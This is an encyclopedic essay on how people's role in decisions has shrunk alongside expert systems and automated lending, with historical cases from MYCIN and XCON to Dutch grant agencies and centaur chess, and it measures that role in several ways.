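# The shrinking human role in partnerships with expert systems, and whether people can be fully removed from the loop

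## What it means for the human role to reach zero

An expert system, in the strict sense, is a computer program that applies rules taken from human experts. More loosely, it is any machine that does an expert's task. People have worked alongside such systems since the 1970s, and the human share of the work has often shrunk as the machines improved. In lending, for example, a loan officer once read an application, checked the applicant's income and debts, and decided whether to approve it. Later, a program computed a credit score, and the officer weighed it against the rest of the file. In some online lending, a program now handles every step alone, from collecting the data to issuing the offer. Upstart, an American online lender, reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart".

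Some writers conclude that in certain systems the human role approaches zero. This raises two questions: whether the role disappears or only moves somewhere harder to see, and whether people should let a machine settle a case alone if it can. Answering the first doesn't settle the second. A bank might be able to dismiss its loan officers and still have reason to keep them, because a refused applicant wants somebody who can answer for the refusal. A bank might also keep loan officers even though they make its decisions worse.

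The last possibility is real, and two terms help to describe it. Augmentation means the person with the machine does better than the person alone. Synergy, or complementarity, means the pair does better than either alone. Suppose a bank officer judges 70% of applicants correctly, a program 90%, and the two together 85%. The program has augmented the officer, but the bank would do better using the program alone. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on human–AI collaboration, reports that teams tend to do worse than the AI alone in judgement and decision tasks, but better in content creation and in formulating problems.

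### Rules and learned systems

A rule-based expert system has two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds facts and if–then rules, which developers write with the help of experts. For example, a lending rule might rate risk as high if monthly debt payments exceed 45% of income and nobody has co-signed. The general-purpose inference engine matches the rules against the known facts and adds each conclusion to those facts, so one rule can trigger another (forward chaining). It can also start from a possible conclusion, such as "this applicant qualifies", look for rules that would establish it, and prompt the user for any missing fact (backward chaining). Since every conclusion comes from particular rules, the system can explain a result by listing the rules that led to it. Well-known examples are MYCIN, which dealt with infectious diseases, and XCON, which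 configured computer orders.

A system that learns from data contains no such list. Its developers supply many past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and a training procedure adjusts numerical parameters until the outputs fit those outcomes. No expert states the rule, and often nobody can work it out from the parameters afterwards. "No human" therefore means something different for the two kinds of system. A rule-based lender still applies the old officer's judgement to every decision after the officer has left, while people influence a learned system less directly, by choosing the data, the outcome to predict and the tests the system must pass. An auditor can follow one refusal through the rules, but needs some further technique to estimate which inputs mattered in a learned model.

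### Loops, levels and stages

A person's role is usually described as in, on or out of the loop of decision and action. A person in the loop approves each decision, like a loan officer who signs every loan. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, like an officer who monitors loan approvals and can halt them. When people are out of the loop, no one approves or monitors individual decisions.

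A finer scale, with ten levels of automation, long predates the current debate. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table paraphrases the condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made standard. The loop terms in the last column are not part of the original scale.

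| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
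| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop only if the person can still undo the act |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

At level 7, whether a person can reverse the system's action depends on the task. A lender can withdraw a mistaken loan approval before the money moves, but an airbag's firing is irreversible.

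According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and never intended it as a design guide. Readers used it as one anyway, and Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Sheridan, who was surprised in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

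One weakness of a single scale is that designers can automate different parts of a task to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided tasks into four classes of function, usually called stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For a loan, the stages are fetching the credit file, estimating the risk of default, choosing to approve or refuse, and sending the contract and the money. A lender could automate everything except the choice, which an officer would make after seeing one recommendation. The lender would be at or near level 10 for three stages and at level 4 for the choice. In the strict sense, the human role reaches zero only when every stage is at level 10.

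Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has a more basic objection: a single scale from human control to computer automation assumes that more automation always means less control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both. His examples include surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. The argument is persuasive for tools that a person steers, but it helps less with a yes-or-no decision about one applicant. If the program's answer stands whatever the officer thinks, the officer does not control that answer, even with a well-designed interface.

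### Four measures that can diverge

"The human role" can refer to at least four quantities, and reporting only one of them can mislead readers about the others.

A person's weight in a decision is how far their judgement moves the outcome. For example, a bank might act on *wh* + (1 − *w*)*m*, where *m* is the program's estimate of an applicant's risk of default, *h* is the loan officer's estimate, and *w* is the officer's weight. At *w* = 0, the bank would do the same thing whatever the officer believed. The weight the officer deserves depends partly on skill, and partly on error correlation (how far the officer and the program err on the same cases and in the same direction) and information overlap (the share of the program's information that the officer already has). A less accurate officer who has met the applicant may still add something that a second reader of the same file would not.

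The rate of intervention is the share of cases in which the person changes what the machine would have done. Hours of work are the time the person spends working. Authority to overrule is the person's power to override the machine, even if they never use it.

A hypothetical bank with 1,000 applications a month shows how widely measures of the human role can differ. Its officers used to spend half an hour on each application, or 500 hours in all. Now a program decides 910 and refers the 90 hardest to the officers, who spend an hour on each. Their hours have fallen by 82%, to 90. They see 9% of the applications and overrule the program's recommendation in nine, or 0.9% of the total. They may have as much influence as ever over the 90 referred cases, and they may still have the authority to reopen any of the other 910. Someone arguing that the human role has nearly vanished would cite the 0.9%,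 but a manager planning next year's staffing would need the figure of 90 hours.

The measures can also diverge in the other direction. An officer who reads every file but signs whatever the program recommends works full hours with full authority and has no effect on the decisions. The rate of intervention alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong, because the program may have been right every time, or the officer may have fallen into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

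The time a person spends on a task can fall sharply while their contribution remains just as important. In the spring and summer of 1957, before expert systems existed, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working time. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one instance, it took several hours of calculation to put six experiments into comparable form, after which he needed only a few seconds to see the answer. A machine that took over the calculation would have saved nearly all of that time but still left the judgement to him. Licklider was the only subject and called the sample inadequate himself, but one case is enough to show that this can happen.

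Upstart's figure of more than 90% is the share of loans made without its own staff taking part, which is a narrower measure than any of the four. Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives 425,356 loans for the first quarter of 2026, 91% of them fully automated, so roughly 38,000 were not. The share varies widely by product, and for home loans it was only a little over a quarter, according to AllMind's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The percentage also counts only loans made, so it can't be used to judge how the company dealt with the people it turned down.

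### The single case and the whole system

All four measures concern what happens to particular applications. The case-level role is what a person contributes to one decision. The system-level role is what people do to design, limit, monitor, correct and answer for the system as a whole.

Upstart's staff have no case-level role in its fully automated loans, by the company's own description. Yet people chose which data the model would use and how much risk lenders and investors would accept, and some institution is legally the lender. *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) reports the company's plan for its own national bank to become the "primary originator" of its loans. That bank would displace the partner banks that are now the lenders of record, while investors would continue to buy the loans. The model could keep producing the same offers for the same applicants,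 with the case-level role still at zero, but a different institution would be responsible for the result.

Devices that act too fast for anyone to step in show the same split. Shneiderman places airbags, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes in the region of high automation and low human control. He adds that they require extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use because the consequences of failure are so serious. These are also forms of human control, which other people exercise before and after the device acts.

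Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial operators, cited a 1975 observation that even heavily automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. This was plainly right about power networks, but it doesn't prove that the system-level role has a fixed minimum size, since engineers can try to automate supervision and improvement too. The observation does show that a system may still depend on people even when no person handles individual cases.

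The distinction also matters for blame. If a machine decided the case, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame. An organisation can hide such a gap by leaving a person nominally in charge. That person may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The standard of meaningful human control aims to prevent both outcomes by requiring that a system respond to human reasons and that its acts be traceable to a person who understands them. An officer's signature on every loan does not by itself meet that standard.

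### Licklider's interim

The idea that partnership with computers is a passing phase is as old as the idea of the partnership itself. Tong calls Licklider's vision a "deep, co-equal partnership" and contrasts it with that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 treated the computer as a tool for augmenting a person. The partnership in Licklider's original text is less equal than "co-equal" suggests. Licklider gave people the goals, hypotheses, criteria and evaluation, and gave computers the routine work in between. Computers would do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status". They have since taken the primary role in one pattern-matching task, estimating who will repay a loan.

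He also wanted people to handle the very improbable situations that no routine covered. But he saw a danger in leaving them only the leftover tasks. In some large systems of his day, he wrote, the operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate. He suggested calling these "humanly extended machines", systems that were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. The roboticist Robin Murphy later proposed a similar, half-serious law, cited by Shneiderman, that any robot system in use will fall short of its intended autonomy and leave people without adequate means of coordinating with it.

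Licklider wrote that symbiosis between people and computers was "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusive to it. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together.

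Licklider took the year 1980 from a group studying research problems for the Air Force. The group estimated that machines alone might by then do much thinking "of military significance", a lower bar than dominance. Licklider inferred that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". With five years of development from 1960, the partnership would end somewhere between 1975 and 2465. That range is so wide that the forecast deserves little credit for its timing. The order of events he predicted is more informative, with machines serving first as aids, then as partners, and then thinking alone. He assigned goal-setting to people more firmly than any other function, but qualified even that with "at least in the early years".

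## Expert systems from 1970 to 2010: how the human role changed

Expert systems from the 1970s onward were the first real test of the sequence Licklider had predicted, and different systems reached different stages of it. Doctors consulted programs but still made every decision themselves. At one computer manufacturer, a program took over checking orders within a few years. Credit clerks and Dutch grants officers lost most of their decisions to programs more gradually. The programs' accuracy explains surprisingly little of the difference.

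### Medical advice

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Its rules came from specialists' experience, which makes it an expert system in the strict sense. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an account by members of the project, describes the intended division of labour: engineers would help experts build the system, and other people would use it for advice. These users were doctors, who would still choose the treatment.

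*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the blinded test that provides the best evidence of MYCIN's quality. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult past cases of meningitis from a county hospital. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed a treatment for every case, working only from written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

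| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
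| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. It is fair to say that it matched good specialists and clearly beat a student. A perfect score was hardly possible because the evaluators disagreed with one another. For one patient, four of the eight evaluators would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, but the other four also wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed a pathogen, but they achieved this by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

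Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. The study also didn't test doctors taking MYCIN's advice, which is how its builders meant it to be used, so the scores can't show whether a doctor and the program together would have done better than either alone. Every prescriber, including MYCIN, relied on people for the first stage of the task, which was examining the patients and writing down the findings.

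MYCIN never entered routine use. It had earned high marks on ten written cases, but Yu and colleagues noted that their test left open whether practising doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost and what the legal implications were. Data entry was also a practical obstacle. Hospitals of the time kept most of their records on paper, so somebody had to type in the answers to MYCIN's questions.

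INTERNIST-1, a broader system from the University of Pittsburgh, ran into similar trouble. It was meant to cover all of internal medicine (Miller, Pople and Myers, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*). Miller, one of its builders, later criticized the way such programs worked. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had adopted too ambitious a model of diagnostic support, and that this helped to explain why so few doctors used their systems. In the Greek Oracle model, a doctor who is stuck enters the patient's findings, answers the program's questions and waits for a diagnosis. The doctor's own knowledge of the patient plays almost no part in the reasoning.

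The Pittsburgh group rebuilt INTERNIST-1 as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes as much more interactive and user-controlled. A doctor could use QMR to look up a disease, or find conditions that would explain a few puzzling findings, and ignore everything else it offered.

Miller and Masarie were probably right that doctors disliked waiting for a verdict, but the change of model didn't bring any one diagnostic program into general use. Miller (1994) conceded in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that none was widely used, though he thought the statement misleading because many systems, most of them simple, had become ubiquitous. The model he and Masarie argued for in 1990 gave doctors back control of the consultation, but doctors had decided each case all along, from before MYCIN to after QMR. Diagnostic AI that issues a result without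 a doctor came only later.

### Configuring computers

At Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, a program took over decisions that technical editors had made about customers' orders. Customers chose the parts for their VAX-11 computers from a long list, and a typical system had about 90 components. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that wouldn't work together. The editors read each order, corrected it and wrote instructions for assembling the machine. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, one of DEC's own AI staff, reports that the editors couldn't keep up and that many attempts to automate the work with ordinary programs had failed.

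John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie-Mellon University then built a rule-based system, R1, which DEC renamed XCON. Given an order, it added or replaced parts as the rules required and worked out where each component went in the cabinets. DEC received it in 1980 with about 750 rules. By the mid-1980s it had 2,500 and configured every VAX-11 system that DEC manufactured in the United States. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy and estimated savings of $25 million a year. If the accuracy figure refers to whole orders, it got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong. DEC could tolerate these errors because a missing cable usually caused nothing worse than delay and expense.

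People's work shifted from configuring orders to maintaining XCON's rules. DEC first gave the system to a group of engineers who had never used its programming language and were mostly not AI experts. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and they had to keep adding more because DEC kept introducing new components. When DEC took on XSEL, a related system that helped sales staff draw up orders, the XCON group had no time for it, so the company had to train other employees. It eventually set up a formal programme with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

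Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. He doesn't count the technical editors before XCON or the maintainers after it, so his account doesn't establish how much labour DEC saved overall, but it does show how the work changed. An editor used knowledge of a disk drive to correct one customer's order, while a maintainer used the same knowledge to correct a rule that would apply to thousands of orders, so a maintainer's mistake would also affect thousands. The rules grew harder to manage, and DEC later had to pay for an expensive rewrite, according to Middlesex University.

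### Credit

American Express already approved most card purchases by computer in the 1980s. Human authorizers handled the rest, such as purchases by cardholders who had unpaid charges or were suddenly spending much more than usual. The Authorizer's Assistant, which went into service in 1988, at first advised these authorizers. It collected the cardholder's records, supplied polite questions to ask over the telephone, and recommended approving or declining the charge, with reasons. Its rules came from experienced authorizers.

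Kingston (1989) reports in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that the system handled 96.5% of transactions correctly in validation tests, against an average of 85% for human authorizers. He doesn't say how the testers established the correct answer. If they used senior authorizers' opinions, the figure measures agreement with experts rather than losses avoided. Unlike the program, the clerks could also make sense of the shop's name, or of an explanation such as a baby born early in the middle of winter. A clerk who used such facts well might have improved on the program's recommendations, but Kingston gives no score for a clerk and the program working together.

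*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), written by staff of American Express and its software supplier, reports that by 1992 the system settled some of the referred charges automatically and passed only the rest, with advice, to an authorizer. The paper is mainly about a sister system, the Credit Assistant, which helped analysts review risky accounts. If the number of cases was unexpectedly high, managers could use a control panel to give the program more authority to resolve certain cases without a person. So whether an analyst reviewed a particular account depended partly on how many other cases were waiting.

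Dr. Dobb's' *AI at AmEx* credits the Authorizer's Assistant with the work of 700 authorizers, which is an estimate of equivalent work, not a count of people who left. *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001) reports that the system was still running in 2001, with more than 3,000 rules at its core, and that its supplier said five people maintained it. *Automating Credit and Collections Decisions at AT&T Capital Corporation* describes a leasing company that started a project to automate credit decisions in 1992 and came to make 73% of those on small requests automatically.

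In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored American company that buys mortgages from lenders, introduced an underwriting program called Loan Prospector. It was an expert system only in the loose sense, because its developers derived its risk estimates from the records of millions of mortgages instead of asking underwriters for rules. Freddie Mac's rival Fannie Mae soon released a similar program. By 2002 about two-thirds of American home mortgages went through such systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Underwriters using the older manual method had often rejected an application for a single serious weakness, whereas a statistical program could weigh that weakness against the applicant's strengths.

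Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) compared the two methods, and a follow-up by Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, gives the main results. The researchers took nearly 1,000 loans from 1993 and 1994 that underwriters had assessed by hand and Freddie Mac had bought under an affordable housing initiative. They ran them through reconstructed versions of Loan Prospector, then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. In the table, a delinquency of 1 is the sample average.

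| Program | Underwriters | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

Where the program and the underwriters disagreed, the program was right far more often. When the rows are combined, loans that the underwriters had accepted had a delinquency of about 1.03, and loans that they had marked "caution" had about 0.96, so their ratings barely predicted who would pay. The corresponding figures for the 1995 version of the program are 0.21 and 1.63.

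This comparison probably understates the underwriters' skill. The sample included only loans that lenders had made, so it left out the applicants underwriters had rejected. It was also small and came from an unusual programme, and the researchers worked for the company that owned Loan Prospector. Even so, these problems can't easily explain such a wide gap.

The underwriters had accepted 51.5% of the loans. The 1995 version of the program would have accepted 44.8% and the 2000 version 87.4%. Gates and colleagues attribute the rise to better prediction. But delinquency among the accepted loans also rose, from 0.21 to about 0.70, so a greater tolerance for risk probably contributed. People at Freddie Mac had to choose how much risk to tolerate. The rise in approvals was large in ordinary business too. When the researchers applied different versions to the applications of 2002, the 1995 version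 accepted 51.8% of those from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83.4%.

Underwriters still handled the files that the program wouldn't accept. The larger change was that one person's decision could affect far more people. A change to Loan Prospector affected borrowers across the country, whereas a strict underwriter affected only the applicants at one office. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) finds that, besides speeding up processing, the programs had wider effects on the supply of credit and house prices.

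### Student grants and traffic fines

Governments went further than lenders in removing people from individual cases. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change through two Dutch agencies. It starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal with citizens directly and have real freedom in applying the rules. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer structures or proposes their decisions. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the computer decides routine cases and the staff develop and maintain the system.

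Officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a student he had seen arrive by car. The agency began to automate in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print decisions. But each automated step required the step before it to follow a standard form, which reduced the officials' freedom. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for every grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

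A new law in 1986 set out in detail how to assess students' applications. From then on, typists entered the forms and the computer decided. A person considered an application only if the student objected. In the 1990s students began to enter their own data electronically, and the typists' jobs started to disappear as well.

Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning or write a ticket. If the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor and then a judge would look at the circumstances. In 1990 the government moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a national computer system. Cameras now photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central collection agency, the CJIB, sent out the fine without anyone judging the case. The fine for a given excess speed was the same whatever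 the circumstances. Under the old law, a driver who could prove that a road sign was missing might have had the fine reduced, but the new law didn't allow this. No official judged a case unless the driver appealed to the prosecutor, and appeals were rare.

The computer therefore took over a smaller task than the officials had performed. Police officers, prosecutors and judges used to decide whether a driver deserved a fine. The new system only checked whether a car had exceeded the speed limit, and the law determined the fine. The change gave drivers more equal treatment and made the process much cheaper.

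According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion remained in the agencies but passed to the system designers, who had to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. For instance, the designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court then rejected their interpretation. Their reading had applied to every student, while an official who misread the rules would have wronged only the students whose cases that official handled.

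Bovens and Zouridis also cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three arrangements, which is a reason not to keep an official in the process merely for reassurance.

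Their summary table gives human involvement in individual cases at the system level as "none", but later figures show that this was an ideal type. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million annual tax returns. The software also determined which cases officials would see. They handled the remaining tax returns, roughly 1.1 million a year, which it had flagged as possible fraud. The child benefit cases left to them often involved another country and data that the agency didn't have.

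Zouridis and colleagues also found that rule-based decisions can be hard to audit in practice. In both agencies, programmers had added to the software for so many years that even the agencies' IT experts couldn't separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Mistakes could also be hard to correct, because officials who withdrew a decision sometimes couldn't delete the code that recorded it and could only attach a note that the decision was wrong.

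### Where people stayed

Where people were removed from individual cases, the inputs tended to be digital, the rules clear, the volume high and the consequences of errors minor. The entries below on the consequences of errors are rough judgements.

| Field | Inputs | Rules | Volume | Typical cost of an error | Who decided cases at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A doctor examines the patient and types in the findings | Specialists often disagree | Few hard cases per doctor | Serious harm or death | The doctor |
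| Computer orders | A list of parts | Parts either fit together or don't | 80,000 orders by 1986 | Delay and spare parts | The program |
| Credit | Account and credit records | Written policy or statistics, which repayment can test | 40,000 mortgage applications a day in one system by 2003 | A bad loan or a lost customer | The program in most cases, people in referred ones |
| Grants and fines | Forms, registers and cameras | Detailed law with fixed amounts | Very large | A modest sum, which an appeal can correct | The program, unless the citizen objected |

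Accuracy is not one of the four because it doesn't distinguish the cases. MYCIN outscored the specialists in its test, much as the Authorizer's Assistant outscored the clerks, yet doctors kept all their decisions while the clerks lost many of theirs. A system may have to match the experts before it can replace them, but MYCIN shows that matching them isn't enough.

In *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, Sviokla (1989) studied MUDMAN, a 1980s system that analysed the fluid, or "mud", that drillers pump down an oil well. Its supplier, Baroid, sold it as an aid to human mud engineers, although it charged the same $350 a day for the system as for an engineer. Somebody still had to collect a bucket of mud at least once a day and test it, each well was different, and a mistake could contribute to a blowout that killed crew members. A rig could also cost up to $500,000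 a day to run, so cutting an engineer's wages would have saved little by comparison.

Nobody can say which of the four features matters most, because there are so few cases and the features so often appear together. Bovens and Zouridis add some conditions for public agencies. Automation is easier where the law has an if–then structure than where it requires officials to weigh competing interests, and easier in one central organisation than in many independent offices. It also needs a coalition of lawyers and system designers, backed by managers who want efficiency.

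People who want to automate a task also help create these features. The government wrote laws that left fewer circumstances to consider, and the agencies got citizens or cameras to supply the data, but neither students' circumstances in 1986 nor speeding in 1990 had become any simpler. An organisation that asks only whether a task is ready for automation may therefore miss how far it can reshape the task, and what it would discard by doing so.

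How serious an error is also depends on whom it affects. A wrongly refused grant does the agency very little harm, but the student may lose a year at university. The Australian government later learned this on a large scale from Robodebt, which automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits.

### The missing failures

All four lines contain famous systems, which are a poor sample because companies rarely publish accounts of projects they abandon. One exception is K:Base, which American Express used in 1984 to try to get better value on international transfers as exchange rates moved. According to Dr. Dobb's, it was too broad and complex, and the company abandoned it. American Express later set up a fund for new technology and expected about half of the projects to fail. When an expert system fails, staff usually go on deciding cases as before, so the missing records probably make it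 look as if people were removed more often than they were.

Some successes are missing too. Richard Barfus, head of the firm that built the Authorizer's Assistant, told Hernandez that expert systems "went undercover". He said his customers were pleased with what they had bought but refused to talk about it because they didn't want competitors to copy them. Barfus had an interest in saying so, but American Express confirmed to Hernandez that its own system had run continuously since 1988 and had kept running for years after the publicity stopped.

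Few independent measurements exist, even for the systems that became known. Sviokla found in 1989 that very few researchers had examined how expert systems affected the organisations that used them. Most figures for the Authorizer's Assistant and Loan Prospector come from the companies that owned them or from their suppliers.

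## Correspondence chess: a partnership measured over decades

Chess players who work with computers have left a far more public record than the owners of the early expert systems. Anyone can replay the games, and the results don't need specialists to rate them, as MYCIN's prescriptions did. Chess programs, which players call engines, are expert systems only in the loose sense, because they choose moves mainly by searching through possible continuations.

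Players also know roughly how strong the machine is. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) points per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. TechSpot puts Stockfish, a leading engine, at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest rating ever reached by Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion. A gap of 800 points implies a score of 99%. Engines earn their ratings mostly against one another, so the number is approximate, but the engine is clearly stronger. Players disagree about whether a person so much weaker than the engine can still improve its play.

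### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he tried a format he called Advanced Chess, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. He wanted to combine the best of human and machine play, as he explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010). His opponent was Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month before. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games prove little, but his explanation makes sense because both men now had the same tactical help, and Topalov had needed it more.

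In 2005 the website Playchess.com held the first of eight "freestyle" tournaments, open to any combination of people and computers. Human–engine teams, known as centaurs, did better than engines playing alone, including Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated only 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and four engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a computer-assisted team of a grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600.

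Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process had beaten strong players with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs were skilled at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into the right positions. Many people later repeated his conclusion as a general rule about working with computers, though it rests on one tournament and a final decided by a single point. The result does show that people can be skilled at using an engine without being strong chess players. The amateurs still had a case-level role, since they influenced particular moves, but they filled it without a grandmaster's knowledge.

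### Engines alone against human–engine teams

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human–engine teams consistently took first place in the eight tournaments. The evidence on move quality is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later version of Stockfish to compare 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the same move as that version of Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half of the top places when ranked by average error size. Teams that compared several engines may have agreed with another engine more often without playing better overall.

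A more direct test came in 2014, at a tournament where 30 participants could play each round as a team or let an engine play alone. In the first 18 of 29 rounds, teams led lone engines 53.5 to 42.5 over 96 games (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*).

| Engine playing alone | Games | Engine won | Drawn | Team won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 8 | 26 | 14 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
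| Houdini 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 96 | 13 | 59 | 24 |

The teams scored 55.7%, but they had White, which moves first, in 54 of the games. Giving both colours equal weight lowers their score to about 54.4%. If each decisive game had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would still have occurred about one time in ten. The equipment also differed. Cryptic, a private engine on unusually powerful hardware, matched the teams, while some teams ran several computers at once. People probably still helped a little in 2014, but these games don't show how much of the teams' advantage came from human judgement rather than hardware.

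Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with White, so Nickel inferred that people helped mainly by exploiting advantages in the opening. They could also compare engines that disagreed, or aim for positions that a known opponent handled badly. But they also used up time and made operating mistakes. In one game between two teams, Erdogan Günes trusted his engines too much when he had the chance to correct them. They rated a queen check as no better than a draw, so he exchanged queens instead. The check would have won through a rook sacrifice that paid off about ten moves later, and his opponent's engine had already found this line.

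*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that a human–engine team won with 20.5 points from 29 games. But in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014), who came sixth, attributed much of the final ranking to blunders and to how reliably the leaders beat the weakest entrants.

### The disappearance of wins

Correspondence players take days over a move, and a world championship final can last years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines. Draws in its world championship finals have risen from about a quarter of games to nearly all of them. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

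| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
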